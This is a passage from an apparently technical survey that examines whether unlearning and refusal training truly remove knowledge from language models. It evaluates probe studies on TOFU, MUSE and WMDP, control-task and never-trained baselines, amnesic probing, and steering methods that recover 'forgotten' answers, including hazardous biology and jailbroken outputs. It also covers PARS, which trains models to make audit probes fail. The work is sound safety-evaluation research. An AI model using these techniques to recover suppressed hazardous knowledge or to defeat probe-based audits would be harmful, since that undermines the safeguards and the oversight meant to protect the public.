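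This is still a linear map from activations to scores, but it is much larger than a four-way probe. With 4,096 activations per token and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the matrix has about 131 million trainable parameters. Its training also starts from weights that already turn activations into fluent text.

The tests on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, used a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model unlearned separately with NPO, a simplified form of NPO called SimNPO, and RMU. Another model judged whether each generated answer implied the true one. For almost all the methods, probes at some layers revealed more than the model's own answers did. However, the model scored only 26.7 on its answers before unlearning, and the three unlearned models still scored between 15.6 and 18.6.

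The contrast is sharper on the MUSE news articles. In one test, LLaMA2-7B had to continue an article word for word. Its overlap score with the true continuation was 56.3 before unlearning, 0.3 after NPO, and 0.0 after two related methods, SURE and SAM. Probes at several layers still recovered a significant amount of the articles' text. In a second test, the models answered questions about the news. Unlearning worked less well here, lowering the score from 63.7 to between 38.7 and 53.4. Probes at the last few layers did better than the models' own outputs, but the outputs also still revealed answers.

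For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues removed the wrong options from the biology questions and asked for written answers, which a language model graded by how much hazardous knowledge they revealed. Zephyr-7B models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO gave written answers that scored nearly zero, yet probes recovered substantial content from their activations. On the original multiple-choice test, RMU had appeared to remove more knowledge than NPO and SimNPO, with 31.2% accuracy compared with 42.5% and 41.6%. But the new probes recovered considerably more from the RMU model than from the NPO and SimNPO models.

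The experiments have no never-trained baseline, so some of the recovered content may come from what the probes learned from the 80% of answers used to train them. This matters most for the WMDP scores, because a grader can give partial credit to an answer that only sounds right for the subject. It matters less for word-for-word recall, because imitating the style of a news report won't reproduce a particular article, though short phrases could overlap.

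### Why the results depend on the probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the disagreement over RMU to differences in what the tests require of a model. A model can fail a multiple-choice question just because it no longer ranks a few tokens correctly at one position, while its activations may still contain enough information to write out the answer.

How each probe handles the answer options may matter just as much. Because the options change from question to question, a four-way probe can only learn to predict which position, A to D, holds the right answer. This works only if the model compares the options with its stored knowledge and represents the result in its activations. If unlearning disrupts this comparison, the probe fails even when the relevant fact is still readable elsewhere. Dingeto's classifier avoids part of this problem by scoring each option from that option's activations.

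| | Li and colleagues | Dingeto | Reisizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe predicts | Position of the correct option | Whether an option is correct | Each token of a written answer |
| Test questions | Half of the benchmark, known or not | Questions the model knew before unlearning | A fifth of the forget-set questions, without options |
| Result for Zephyr-7B after RMU or a later form of it | Slightly above 25% | 46%, above the 28–40% on questions that models had never learned | More leakage than after NPO or SimNPO |

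The results also differ because Li and colleagues' test included questions that the model had probably never known the answers to, while Dingeto left such questions out. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 63.7% of the biology questions in Li and colleagues' test correctly, some of them by lucky guesses, so it probably never knew the answers to more than a third of them. These questions lower the probe's average whatever RMU did, but they can't explain a score close to chance on their own.

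The written-answer probe used by Reisizadeh and colleagues found more leakage in the RMU models than multiple choice did, but their claim that it is a strictly stronger measure goes too far. A multiple-choice probe could detect a trace of the answer that is enough to pick it from four options but too weak to guide a whole written sentence. The two kinds of probe measure different things, and the written answer is more relevant to concerns about misuse.

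A further complication arises when a method trains against the probe itself. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose one, called PARS, that minimizes

forget loss + *α* · retain loss − *β* · probe loss

where the probe loss is the average error of the best probes they can train at a few chosen layers, and *α* and *β* set how much each term counts. The minus sign rewards the model for making those probes fail. On the question about the celebrity's stag party, the layer-28 probe had recovered the right year from the NPO model. On the PARS model, it produced a phrase about Silicon Valley. But layer 28 was one of the four layers that PARS had trained against, so this failure is a poor guide to whether the answer survives in another layer or another form.

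### Refusal-trained models

There is much less direct evidence for refusal training. In the most substantial study, Shrivastava and Holtzman used probes to predict jailbroken answers from neutral sentences. They tested Yi-6B and two versions of Gemma 2, with two and nine billion parameters. For questions about a country's average IQ, the correlation between predicted and jailbroken answers was above 0.8 across the models. For questions about occupations, the correlations were clearly lower in the two smaller models than in the largest, but still reached around 0.6 in many cases. A correlation of 0.7 means the predictions account for about half of the variation in the answers. The reported correlations are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer gave the best result on the held-out examples.

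In their most useful experiment for judging safety training, they trained probes on the activations of base models, which had not yet learned to refuse, and on the answers those models gave without a jailbreak. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to each model's chat version. On many questions, especially those about countries, these probes predicted the chat model's jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat model itself. They could only do so if refusal training had left the information in roughly the same form and place. The probes could not have learned the answers from the chat model's activations, although they could still have learned general associations from the base model.

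The transfer was inconsistent and often failed for political figures and invented names, where ordinary probes had mostly done badly too. Shrivastava and Holtzman also tried reading the activations while the model processed the jailbreak prompt instead of the neutral sentence. With one of their two jailbreaks, this raised the correlation by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. With the other, the change ranged from a drop of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9. As they acknowledge, the model may therefore have formed some of the answers in response to the prompt.

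The study covers a narrow kind of refused knowledge. All the answers are single numbers, and the models refused some questions because they were uncertain, not because the answer would be dangerous. A country's supposed average IQ, for example, is an offensive generalisation that a model can absorb from scattered text. The experiments don't test whether a probe could read a procedure for handling a pathogen, which has many parts that must all be right, from a model that refuses to describe it.

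The only other direct evidence is a brief, informal test described in a comment under *An experiment on hidden cognition*, a forum post about extracting hidden information from models. The commenter asked a model for the median of a list of numbers. In a second version, the prompt added that the answer would help the user carry out a harmful plan, and the model refused. Probes predicted the correct median about equally well in both cases. The commenter took this to mean that the model still worked out the answer when it refused. The comment gives no accuracy figures and does not name the model.

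In the commenter's example list, the median and the mean are both 25. A linear probe could approximate the mean by combining whatever the activations contain about the separate numbers, so if the other lists were similar, the probe might have done the arithmetic instead of the model. Even if the model computed the median, everything it needed was in the prompt, so the test doesn't show whether refusal training leaves stored hazardous knowledge intact.

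## Whether the probe reads the model's knowledge or learns the answers itself

The doubt about the median test applies to every probe, because an observer has to train it on some correct answers before it can predict others. The second premise of the argument, that the score reflects what the model stored, fails if the probe could have scored just as well without that stored knowledge. This can happen in three ways:

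- The probe learns the answers, or a pattern in them, from its own training examples. If several questions concern the same virus, the answers to some of them can help with the rest.
- The wording gives the answer away. If the correct option tends to be longer or more carefully qualified than the wrong ones, a classifier can pick up on that.
- General knowledge makes the answer guessable. A model that knows ordinary biology can rule out options that make no biological sense, even if it never read about the hazardous subject.

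### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they designed a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always have tag 17, for example. Nothing in English grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorize which word goes with which tag, and it can only do this for words in its training data. They define

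selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that does well on real tags and badly on random ones is selective. The table shows three of their probes.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with a weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

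The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the nonlinear one can memorize nearly any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probes also memorized most of the random tags. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one ranks higher. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy advantage may arise because its activations make individual words easier to identify.

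If this control gives every hazardous question its own random answer, no probe can predict the answers to held-out questions, so the control accuracy stays at chance. The random labels must instead be assigned to something that appears in both the training and the test questions, as words do in Hewitt and Liang's task.

Suppose a four-option test has 20 questions about each of 20 invented authors. For the control task, the experimenter gives each author a random letter, which becomes the "answer" to every question about that author. If the experimenter splits the questions at random, the probe trains on some questions about every author, so it can learn each author's letter. It might then score 80% on the real answers and 70% on the random letters, a selectivity of 10 points. If the experimenter instead puts all the questions about an author into either training or testing, the probe can't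 predict the random letters for the test authors, and its control accuracy falls to about 25%. A score of 60% on the real answers would then give a selectivity of 35 points, and would be better evidence of stored knowledge than the earlier 80%.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different kind of shortcut. Its probes predict whether an activation vector from a model's chain of reasoning will help the model recover the answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a vector's position. To check this, the experimenters trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. The real probes scored higher by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is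 perfect. A study of hazardous knowledge could shuffle answers among questions about the same virus to check that its probe has learned more than the kind of answer typical of the topic.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question, but this is too strong for stored knowledge. Randomizing the labels also removes any help from general knowledge and clues in the wording. If the correct option is often the longest, a probe that always picks the longest option would do well on the real answers and badly on random ones, so it would look selective without reading any of the model's stored knowledge.

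Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the activations may help with the random task too, so the high score on random tags isn't due only to the probe's own ability to learn. Activations that clearly identify each word make it easier to learn any labels attached to words.

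Experimenters can randomize the activations instead of the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that the two controls are equivalent. But random activations contain no general knowledge, so they can't show how well a probe would do on a normal model that had never learned the hazardous facts.

### Why a simple probe is not enough

Researchers often defend a probe result by saying that a linear probe is too simple to learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on random tags, which weakens that defence. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the defence in principle and argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

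They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a label *T* and an activation vector *R*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the activations, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can measure the second term directly, but a probe's average error on new examples is never smaller than it, apart from sampling noise. This gives

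*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − average of −log₂ *p*(correct answer)

With four equally likely answers, *H*(*T*) is 2 bits. A probe with an average error of 1.5 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.5 bits about the answer. If a larger probe reduces the error to 1.2 bits, the activations contain at least 0.8 bits. The larger probe gives the better estimate, and on this view its size is no reason to distrust it.

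Pimentel and colleagues still want a comparison to put the result in context. They apply a function **c** that strips some information out of the activations, and define the gain as

gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; **c**(*R*))

In their experiments, **c** keeps only the identity of each word and discards its context. For grammatical tags, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate than word identity alone in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relations between words, they gave a higher estimate in every language, but by no more than 12%. Most of what the probes seemed to find in BERT was available from the words alone. The equivalent check for a hazardous question is to train a classifier on the text of the question and answer options, without using the model.

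Under their framework, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentences do, because BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations. The same reasoning applies to questions about viruses. Each question has one correct answer, so the question contains all the information needed to determine the answer. So do the activations of any network that gives every question its own vector, even a network with random weights, because an observer with a complete answer key could look up the answers from those vectors. Mutual information therefore can't show whether a model stored a fact. This also limits the theorem by Reisizadeh and colleagues, since its lower bound on the information in the activations could be positive for a network that never learned the answers.

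The useful measure is how easily a probe learns to label new examples correctly from a limited number of labelled ones. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this ease of extraction needs a better definition. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits used to describe the probe, so a probe that has to memorize its labels scores badly even if it ends up accurate. Whichever measure researchers choose, they should compare its value for an unlearned model with its value for a model that lacks the knowledge.

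### The never-trained baseline

Comparing the unlearned model with a model never trained on the target material addresses all three alternative explanations. If the observer trains the same kind of probe on the same labels for both models, the probe has the same opportunity in each case to learn from its examples, exploit the wording and draw on general knowledge. If the models are otherwise comparable, a higher score on the unlearned model is evidence that it retains something from the target material.

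*Erased, but Not Gone* applies this control to ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The experimenters removed the airplane class with several unlearning methods and retrained a network without airplane images. They then kept the rest of each network fixed and trained a new linear last layer on all ten classes with the correct labels. The table covers the five methods that reduced the network's own accuracy on airplanes to exactly zero.

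| Network | Probe accuracy, airplanes | Probe accuracy, other classes | Excess over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 98.1% | 72% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 97.5% | 56% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 97.4% | 47% |
| UNSIR | 54.2% | 23.9% | 17% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 98.1% | 2% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 45.1% | 98.3% | 0% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, shows how far each score lies between the retrained network and the original:

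excess = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained)

For Amnesiac, this is (74.7 − 45.1) / (98.2 − 45.1), or about 56%. For SCRUB it is about 2%. Using chance accuracy (10%) as the floor would raise SCRUB's figure to 41%, but the retrained network, which never learned the class, would get 40%. A network that can tell birds, ships and trucks apart has features that also help to separate airplanes, and the probe learns to use them from its own labelled examples.

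The excess is only a position on a scale of accuracies, so an excess of 56% does not mean that 56% of the network's knowledge survived. It also needs to be read alongside the probe's accuracy on the classes that the network was supposed to keep. UNSIR's excess is fairly low, but the probe got only 23.9% on those classes, so the method damaged the network generally.

SCRUB's result is more interesting because the other classes remained intact. It suggests that a linear probe gained almost nothing from the network's earlier training on airplanes. The result does not show that SCRUB produced the same network as retraining. On a measure of how similarly two networks arrange their activations for airplanes, SCRUB's network scored 0.52 against the retrained networks, which averaged 0.80 against each other.

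The comparison has some weaknesses. The experimenters don't mention separate test pictures for the probe, so part of each score may come from fitting the pictures it trained on. The original and retrained networks also started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection, which may have helped the probe on both. The experimenters retrained the network many times for their other measurements, but they report only one retrained score for the probe. Without a range of scores, readers can't tell whether SCRUB's 0.9-point difference from the baseline is more than random variation between training runs.

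Baselines also vary a lot between experiments. When Gao and colleagues removed a class from CIFAR-10, a probe on their retrained network scored 77.4%, far above the 45.1% here. Using a baseline from another paper could easily make a positive excess appear negative.

A suitable baseline for a language model is easy to get when the facts are invented, but for hazardous biology, researchers would have to train a second model from scratch with the relevant documents filtered out.

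For the unlearned Zephyr-7B, Dingeto used questions that models had never learned to estimate how well a probe could score without stored knowledge. Scores on those questions ranged from 28% to 40%. The probe scored 91% before unlearning and 46% after, so it kept about 29% of its original margin over the lowest baseline and 12% of its margin over the highest. The confidence interval for the 46% extends down to 39%, so the result is only weak evidence of survival if the highest baseline is correct. Even that baseline may be too low. Dingeto tested the unlearned model on questions it had previously known, and models may know some answers partly because they are easy to guess. Questions that no model learned are probably harder to guess, so scores on them may underestimate what a probe could do without stored knowledge.

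### Memorized passages and leave-one-out testing

A probe can reach a perfect score without detecting whether a model has memorized a text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) studied passages that language models can recite almost word for word, such as standard software licences. For each passage, they wrote a paraphrase of similar style and length that the model could not recite. A probe trained to separate one memorized passage from its paraphrase scored 100% on every model they tested, but it could do this from the wording alone.

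They prevented this with a leave-one-out design. They trained the probe on six of the seven passages and their paraphrases, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this until every pair had been left out once. Because the probe isn't trained on the passage it is tested on, it can't succeed by learning that passage's particular words and has to use something that memorized passages have in common.

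The design doesn't remove every clue in the wording, so they added a second control. They wrote another paraphrase of each passage and tested whether a leave-one-out probe could separate the two paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorized. In the middle layers it scored about 70% on GPT-2 Medium and 80% on Mistral-7B, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They subtracted this score from the main one:

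gap = accuracy(memorized against paraphrase) − accuracy(paraphrase against second paraphrase)

The gap averaged 0.35 on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, 0.19 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 on Mistral-7B.

A copy of Pythia-70M with random weights also showed a gap, averaging 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same seven passages. A network that had learned nothing therefore produced about three fifths of the effect, even after both earlier controls. The two networks are easier to distinguish layer by layer than by their averages. The random network's gap fell to −0.04 in the last layer, while the trained model's peaked at 0.64 in the fourth layer and was still 0.24 in the last.

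Another reason for caution about the licences is that the memorized versions are natural legal text, while the paraphrases include phrases such as "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". A probe might detect altered text in general, and comparing two altered versions would not reveal this. Rupa and Andy partly address the problem with a second set of 30 passages from Pythia's training data, which they compared with other real documents that the model reproduced poorly. The gap peaked at 0.41 in that comparison, but 28 of the 30 passages came from GitHub, so the result may not apply to other kinds of text.

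The best evidence in the paper that a trace of stored material survived comes from a tiny model with about 800,000 weights. Rupa and Andy taught it nine secret continuations, then trained it to imitate a similar model that had never memorized them. This reduced the probability it gave the secrets from about 98% to almost zero. At the best layer, the leave-one-out probe scored 100% before the imitation training and 92% after it, compared with 66% on the model that had never memorized the secrets. The probe therefore kept about 77% of its original advantage over that baseline.

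Even so, the probe detects only that the model has memorized a passage, not its content. The same signal might appear in a model that recognises a text but can no longer recite it. To test how the signal relates to recall, Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the activations at Pythia-70M's fourth layer. The gap at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still recited the passages. The average probability it gave to each correct token fell by only 5% to 11%, depending on the passage. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal, so the removal was incomplete, but it shows that the model barely needed that direction at that layer to recite the text.

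Rupa and Andy also trained the model to suppress the same direction throughout its layers, which reduced recall much more. A new probe on the last layer then put every held-out passage in the wrong class. Reversing the probe's answers would classify every passage correctly, so an auditor who took the 0% accuracy as a sign of complete erasure would be mistaken. They therefore recommend reporting the higher of accuracy and one minus accuracy.

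That correction and choosing the best of several layers both raise the score expected from guessing. In 200 shuffles of the labels on Pythia-70M, with both in place, about one in twenty scored 93% or more, so a very high score on a test with only seven passages can be luck.

### Written-answer probes without a baseline

These controls matter most for the probes that write out answers, because a replacement output matrix with 131 million trainable parameters has a lot of room to learn the answers itself. On the MUSE news questions, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained the probe on 80 question-answer pairs and tested it on 20. They don't report a never-trained baseline or a random-label control in the main text or appendices.

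The missing baseline is a bigger problem than the size of the matrix. A large probe can memorize its 80 training answers, but that alone won't let it answer 20 unrelated questions correctly. The greater risk is that the questions are related. TOFU's forget set has 400 question-answer pairs about 20 authors, and Reisizadeh and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the pairs about one author together. If they split the pairs at random, the probe would have trained on about 16 answers about each author. Those answers could include an author's birthplace or usual genre, which might help with the remaining questions.

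Comparisons between unlearning methods provide a partial control. The probes for the RMU, NPO and SimNPO models all trained on the same biology answers, so what they learned from those answers can't fully explain why the probe recovered more from the RMU model. But the difference could reflect how much general biology each method left readable rather than how many hazardous facts survived.

A baseline would be easy to run for two of the three benchmarks. The MUSE questions come from BBC news published after August 2023, and Meta released LLaMA2-7B in July 2023. A copy not trained on the articles could not have learned their content, so it would show how much the probe gets from its 80 examples and from older news. For TOFU, the same small LLaMA model could serve as the baseline before it is trained on the invented authors. Only the biology questions would require a specially trained model.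 Until somebody runs these comparisons, it will be unclear how much of the short-answer results comes from facts stored in the model and how much from what the probes learned.

### What a probe study needs to report

To support the claim that a probe reads stored knowledge, a study should report:

- the score of the same probe on a never-trained model, preferably on several to show the variation, or a reason why a substitute is good enough;
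- how the experimenters split the questions, with all questions about one person, organism or document on the same side;
- the probe's score on random labels attached to names or topics that occur in both the training and the test questions;
- the score of a classifier that sees only the text of the questions and options;
- the probe's scores on the original model and on knowledge that the unlearned model was meant to keep;
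- the number of test questions, the uncertainty in each score, how the experimenters chose the layer, and any scores well below chance.

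## Removing and steering the readable information

A probe that passes all these checks may still show only what an outside observer can read from the activations. The argument's third premise is that the model itself can use this information, or could after a small change. Researchers test this by altering the activations while the model runs and observing the output. They can remove the information a probe found to see whether the model needed it, or push the activations in a chosen direction to see whether missing answers come back.

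### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a form of this removal test that many later studies have copied.

Take a probe that scores each activation vector *h* by its position along a direction *w*. Subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *w* gives

*h̃* = *h* − (*w* · *h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

The probe now gives every input the same score. But a model may carry the same information along several directions, so a new probe trained on the altered activations may find it again. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, deleted its directions, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

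One study deleted six grammatical properties, one at a time, from BERT's last-layer activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT could see the word it was predicting, so its accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
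| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed word classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad word classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes read phrase boundaries more accurately than grammatical relations, but deleting the boundary information did not hurt performance on the task. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task. The two rows for phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model can carry readable information without needing it, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant.

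Whether a model uses the information also depends on the task. BERT predicted hidden words with 57.7% accuracy before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT made slight use of phrase boundaries when predicting a hidden word from its context. Similarly, a hazardous fact could have no effect on a model's answers to one set of test questions and still affect its answers to others.

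Deleting anything from the activations might do damage, so the last column of the table is a control for this. A second control tests whether the procedure deleted more than intended. The experimenters gave the damaged model the correct labels as a separate input and retrained its word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the loss. Accuracy recovered to above 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%.

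That exception points to a problem with the method. To delete the grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, which left little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for three of the properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). For two of them, removing the same number of random directions did more damage than removing the property.

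They then tried two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation for all other labels to the average for that label. LEACE is a related method with a mathematical guarantee that no linear probe can read the property afterwards. Neither removed more than 45 directions. Deleting grammatical relations reduced word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than one point. BERT therefore does use this information, but removing it lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points, well below the original method's estimate of 87.

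A removal test can also make information look less important than it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a model may behave normally after a removal because it has another copy of the information or another way to reach the same output. Rupa and Andy ran into a version of this problem when they deleted a signal and later layers partly rebuilt it.

### Readable information that has no effect

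*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a study of image models that count objects, shows in more detail how information can be readable in one place and affect the output in another. The experimenters trained a 12-layer model to count one to ten black shapes in an image until it made no mistakes. The model has an activation vector for each small image patch and one extra vector, the summary token, which collects information from the patches and produces the final count.

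They tested which activations mattered by copying them from the model's run on one image into its run on another. In one example, the first image contained two shapes and the second contained only one of them, in the same place. Copying the shared shape's middle-layer activation from the first run into the second changed the model's count from 1 to 2. Because the shape was identical in both images, its activation must have contained information about the rest of the first image, even though probes could not read the count accurately at that layer. In the final layers, probe accuracy was above 90%, but copying the activations had no effect.

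The summary token had a different mismatch. Probes read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the prediction only in the final layers. A likely explanation, which the paper offers as preliminary, is that the model is still moving information from the patches to the summary token in the middle layers and has stopped by the final layers. The patches still encode an accurate count at that point, but the model no longer uses it.

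The middle-layer signal seems to be rough as well as hard to read. When the original image had three shapes, copying one shape's activation into a run that showed only that shape raised the count from 1 to 2, but never to the correct 3. The same general pattern appeared in 20 pairs of images, all tested on one trained model.

*Decodability is Not Causality* looks for a similar mismatch within a single probe. The experimenters gave Gemma-2-9B, a chat model with nine billion weights, factual statements and told it to answer deceptively whether each was true or false. A linear probe separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. To find out which parts of the probe's direction mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation vector as a sum of features:

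*h* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

Each of the 16,384 features has a fixed direction **d**ᵢ, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly it is active for a given input. The experimenters ranked the features by how closely **d**ᵢ lines up with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in *f*ᵢ shifts the model toward "True" or "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the two or so expected by chance.

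They then subtracted chosen features from the activations and counted how often the model changed its answer. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model always replied with "True" or "False", so broken output did not cause the flips.

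The difference shrank when the experimenters chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The ranking method also matters a great deal. When the experimenters picked 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's score on real inputs, instead of by direction alone, removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers, nearly as many as removing the probe's whole direction (18.1%). The model was therefore using much of what this probe read, and the paper's title fits only the features that line up with the probe but have little effect on the answers.

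In one test on 800 statements, removing the features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes didn't make the model more honest. Removing the features made the model less likely to answer "True", whether or not that was correct. An intervention can therefore change a model's answers without recovering any knowledge.

Language models also sometimes fail to use information they have just read. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models prompts that assigned values to names, followed by filler text and a question about one of the values. In one setting where Qwen2.5-3B often chose a wrong value, a linear probe on its last layer identified the right one in 74% of those errors, compared with about 2% by chance. When they repeated the correct value close to the question, the model's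 right answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400 in one of the hardest versions of the task. But repeating the value gives the model the answer again, so this result doesn't show that the model could have used the trace the probe detected.

### Inert information after safety training

None of these experiments tested whether information that has no effect on a model's output could be made to affect it. In principle, a new connection could let the model use the unused counts in the final-layer patches, as with the unused units in the network that adds three numbers. A new connection could also let an unlearned model use a hazardous answer that a probe can read but that has no effect on what the model outputs.

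Removal can still help in an unlearned model if the experimenter combines it with a recovery method. Suppose a method brings back half of the forgotten answers. The experimenter can delete the probe's direction and try the method again. If the same answers return, the recovery probably didn't depend on what the probe read, unless the model had another copy. If they don't return, but do return when random directions are deleted instead, the probe was reading something that the recovery needs. This is a more direct test of the third premise than removal alone, since it tests whether the information is used after unlearning rather than before.

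### Steering

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* **v**

Here **v** is the steering vector and *α* sets its strength. The weights don't change, and the same **v** is used for every question. Experimenters usually build **v** by averaging the difference between two sets of activations, such as those of a model before and after unlearning.

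The vector must not contain the answers the experiment is supposed to recover. Suppose someone computed **v** for a single forgotten question by subtracting the unlearned model's activation from the original model's. Adding **v** to the unlearned model's activation would reproduce the original activation exactly, including the answer, even if unlearning had erased everything. Computing **v** from other questions avoids this.

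A toy example shows what such a vector can and cannot recover. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first encodes the answer, which is A if positive and B if negative. The model gives that answer only when the second number is positive, and otherwise says it doesn't know. Before unlearning, the activation for one forgotten question was (−2, 2), so the model answered B. The experimenter computes **v** from two unrelated questions, whose activations before unlearning were (2, 1) and (−2, 2), and adds it to the unlearned model's activation for the forgotten question with *α* = 1.

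| What unlearning did to every question | Activation after unlearning | **v** | Activation after steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the second number by 3 | (−2, −1) | (0, 3) | (−2, 2) | B (correct) |
| Also set the first number to 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | A guess |
| Only reversed the sign of the first number | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | A (wrong) |

In the first row, the vector contains nothing about this question, and the −2 that makes the answer B was already in the unlearned model. Because the vector is the same for every question, it can't by itself produce B for some questions and A for others. If steering with such a vector brings back many different answers, and guessing can't explain them, the model must still store the information behind them.

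In the second row, the information is gone. Steering makes the model answer again, but only with guesses, so a model that stops saying "I don't know" has not necessarily recovered any information. In the third row, all the information is still there, and reversing one sign would restore every answer, but the changes on the two other questions cancel out, so the steering vector is zero. Failed steering is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost an answer, because it may only mean that adding a single vector cannot undo what the training did.

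### Recovering facts about invented authors

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, steered models that had unlearned two of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They translated the questions and answers from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught them to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and then trained the models to forget the two authors. Their main unlearning method was a form of preference training in which the preferred reply was that the model didn't know. Another model graded each answer by whether it and the true answer implied each other. When Qwen was taught, trained to forget and questioned in English, unlearning lowered its score on the two authors from 93 to about 3.

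To build the steering vector, they took a different group of authors, whom the unlearned model was meant to remember, and trained an auxiliary copy of the model to forget those instead. They ran the original and the auxiliary copy on the same questions about this group and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer. This gives a direction **g** of length one, pointing from the original's activations towards those of the model that had forgotten. They then subtracted it from the activations of the model that had forgotten the target authors:

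*h*′ = *h* − *α* ‖*h*‖ **g**

Multiplying by ‖*h*‖, the length of the activation vector, keeps the push in proportion to the activations. The vector **g** was built without any questions about the target authors, so it should not contain their birthplaces or book titles.

Steering restored more than half of the lost English score in Qwen. The paper puts overall recovery at 50% of the unlearned knowledge for Qwen and 90% for Gemma. Vectors computed only from English questions also recovered some answers in the other four languages. Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with vectors from Chinese questions and with two other unlearning methods. The table gives the best recovery score they report for each language.

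| Model, unlearning method and source of vector | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, "I don't know" training, Chinese questions | 68.2% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 38.2% | 56.2% |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 55.8% | 80.6% | 41.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemma, NPO | 69.0% | 63.3% | 57.5% | 66.0% | 51.5% |

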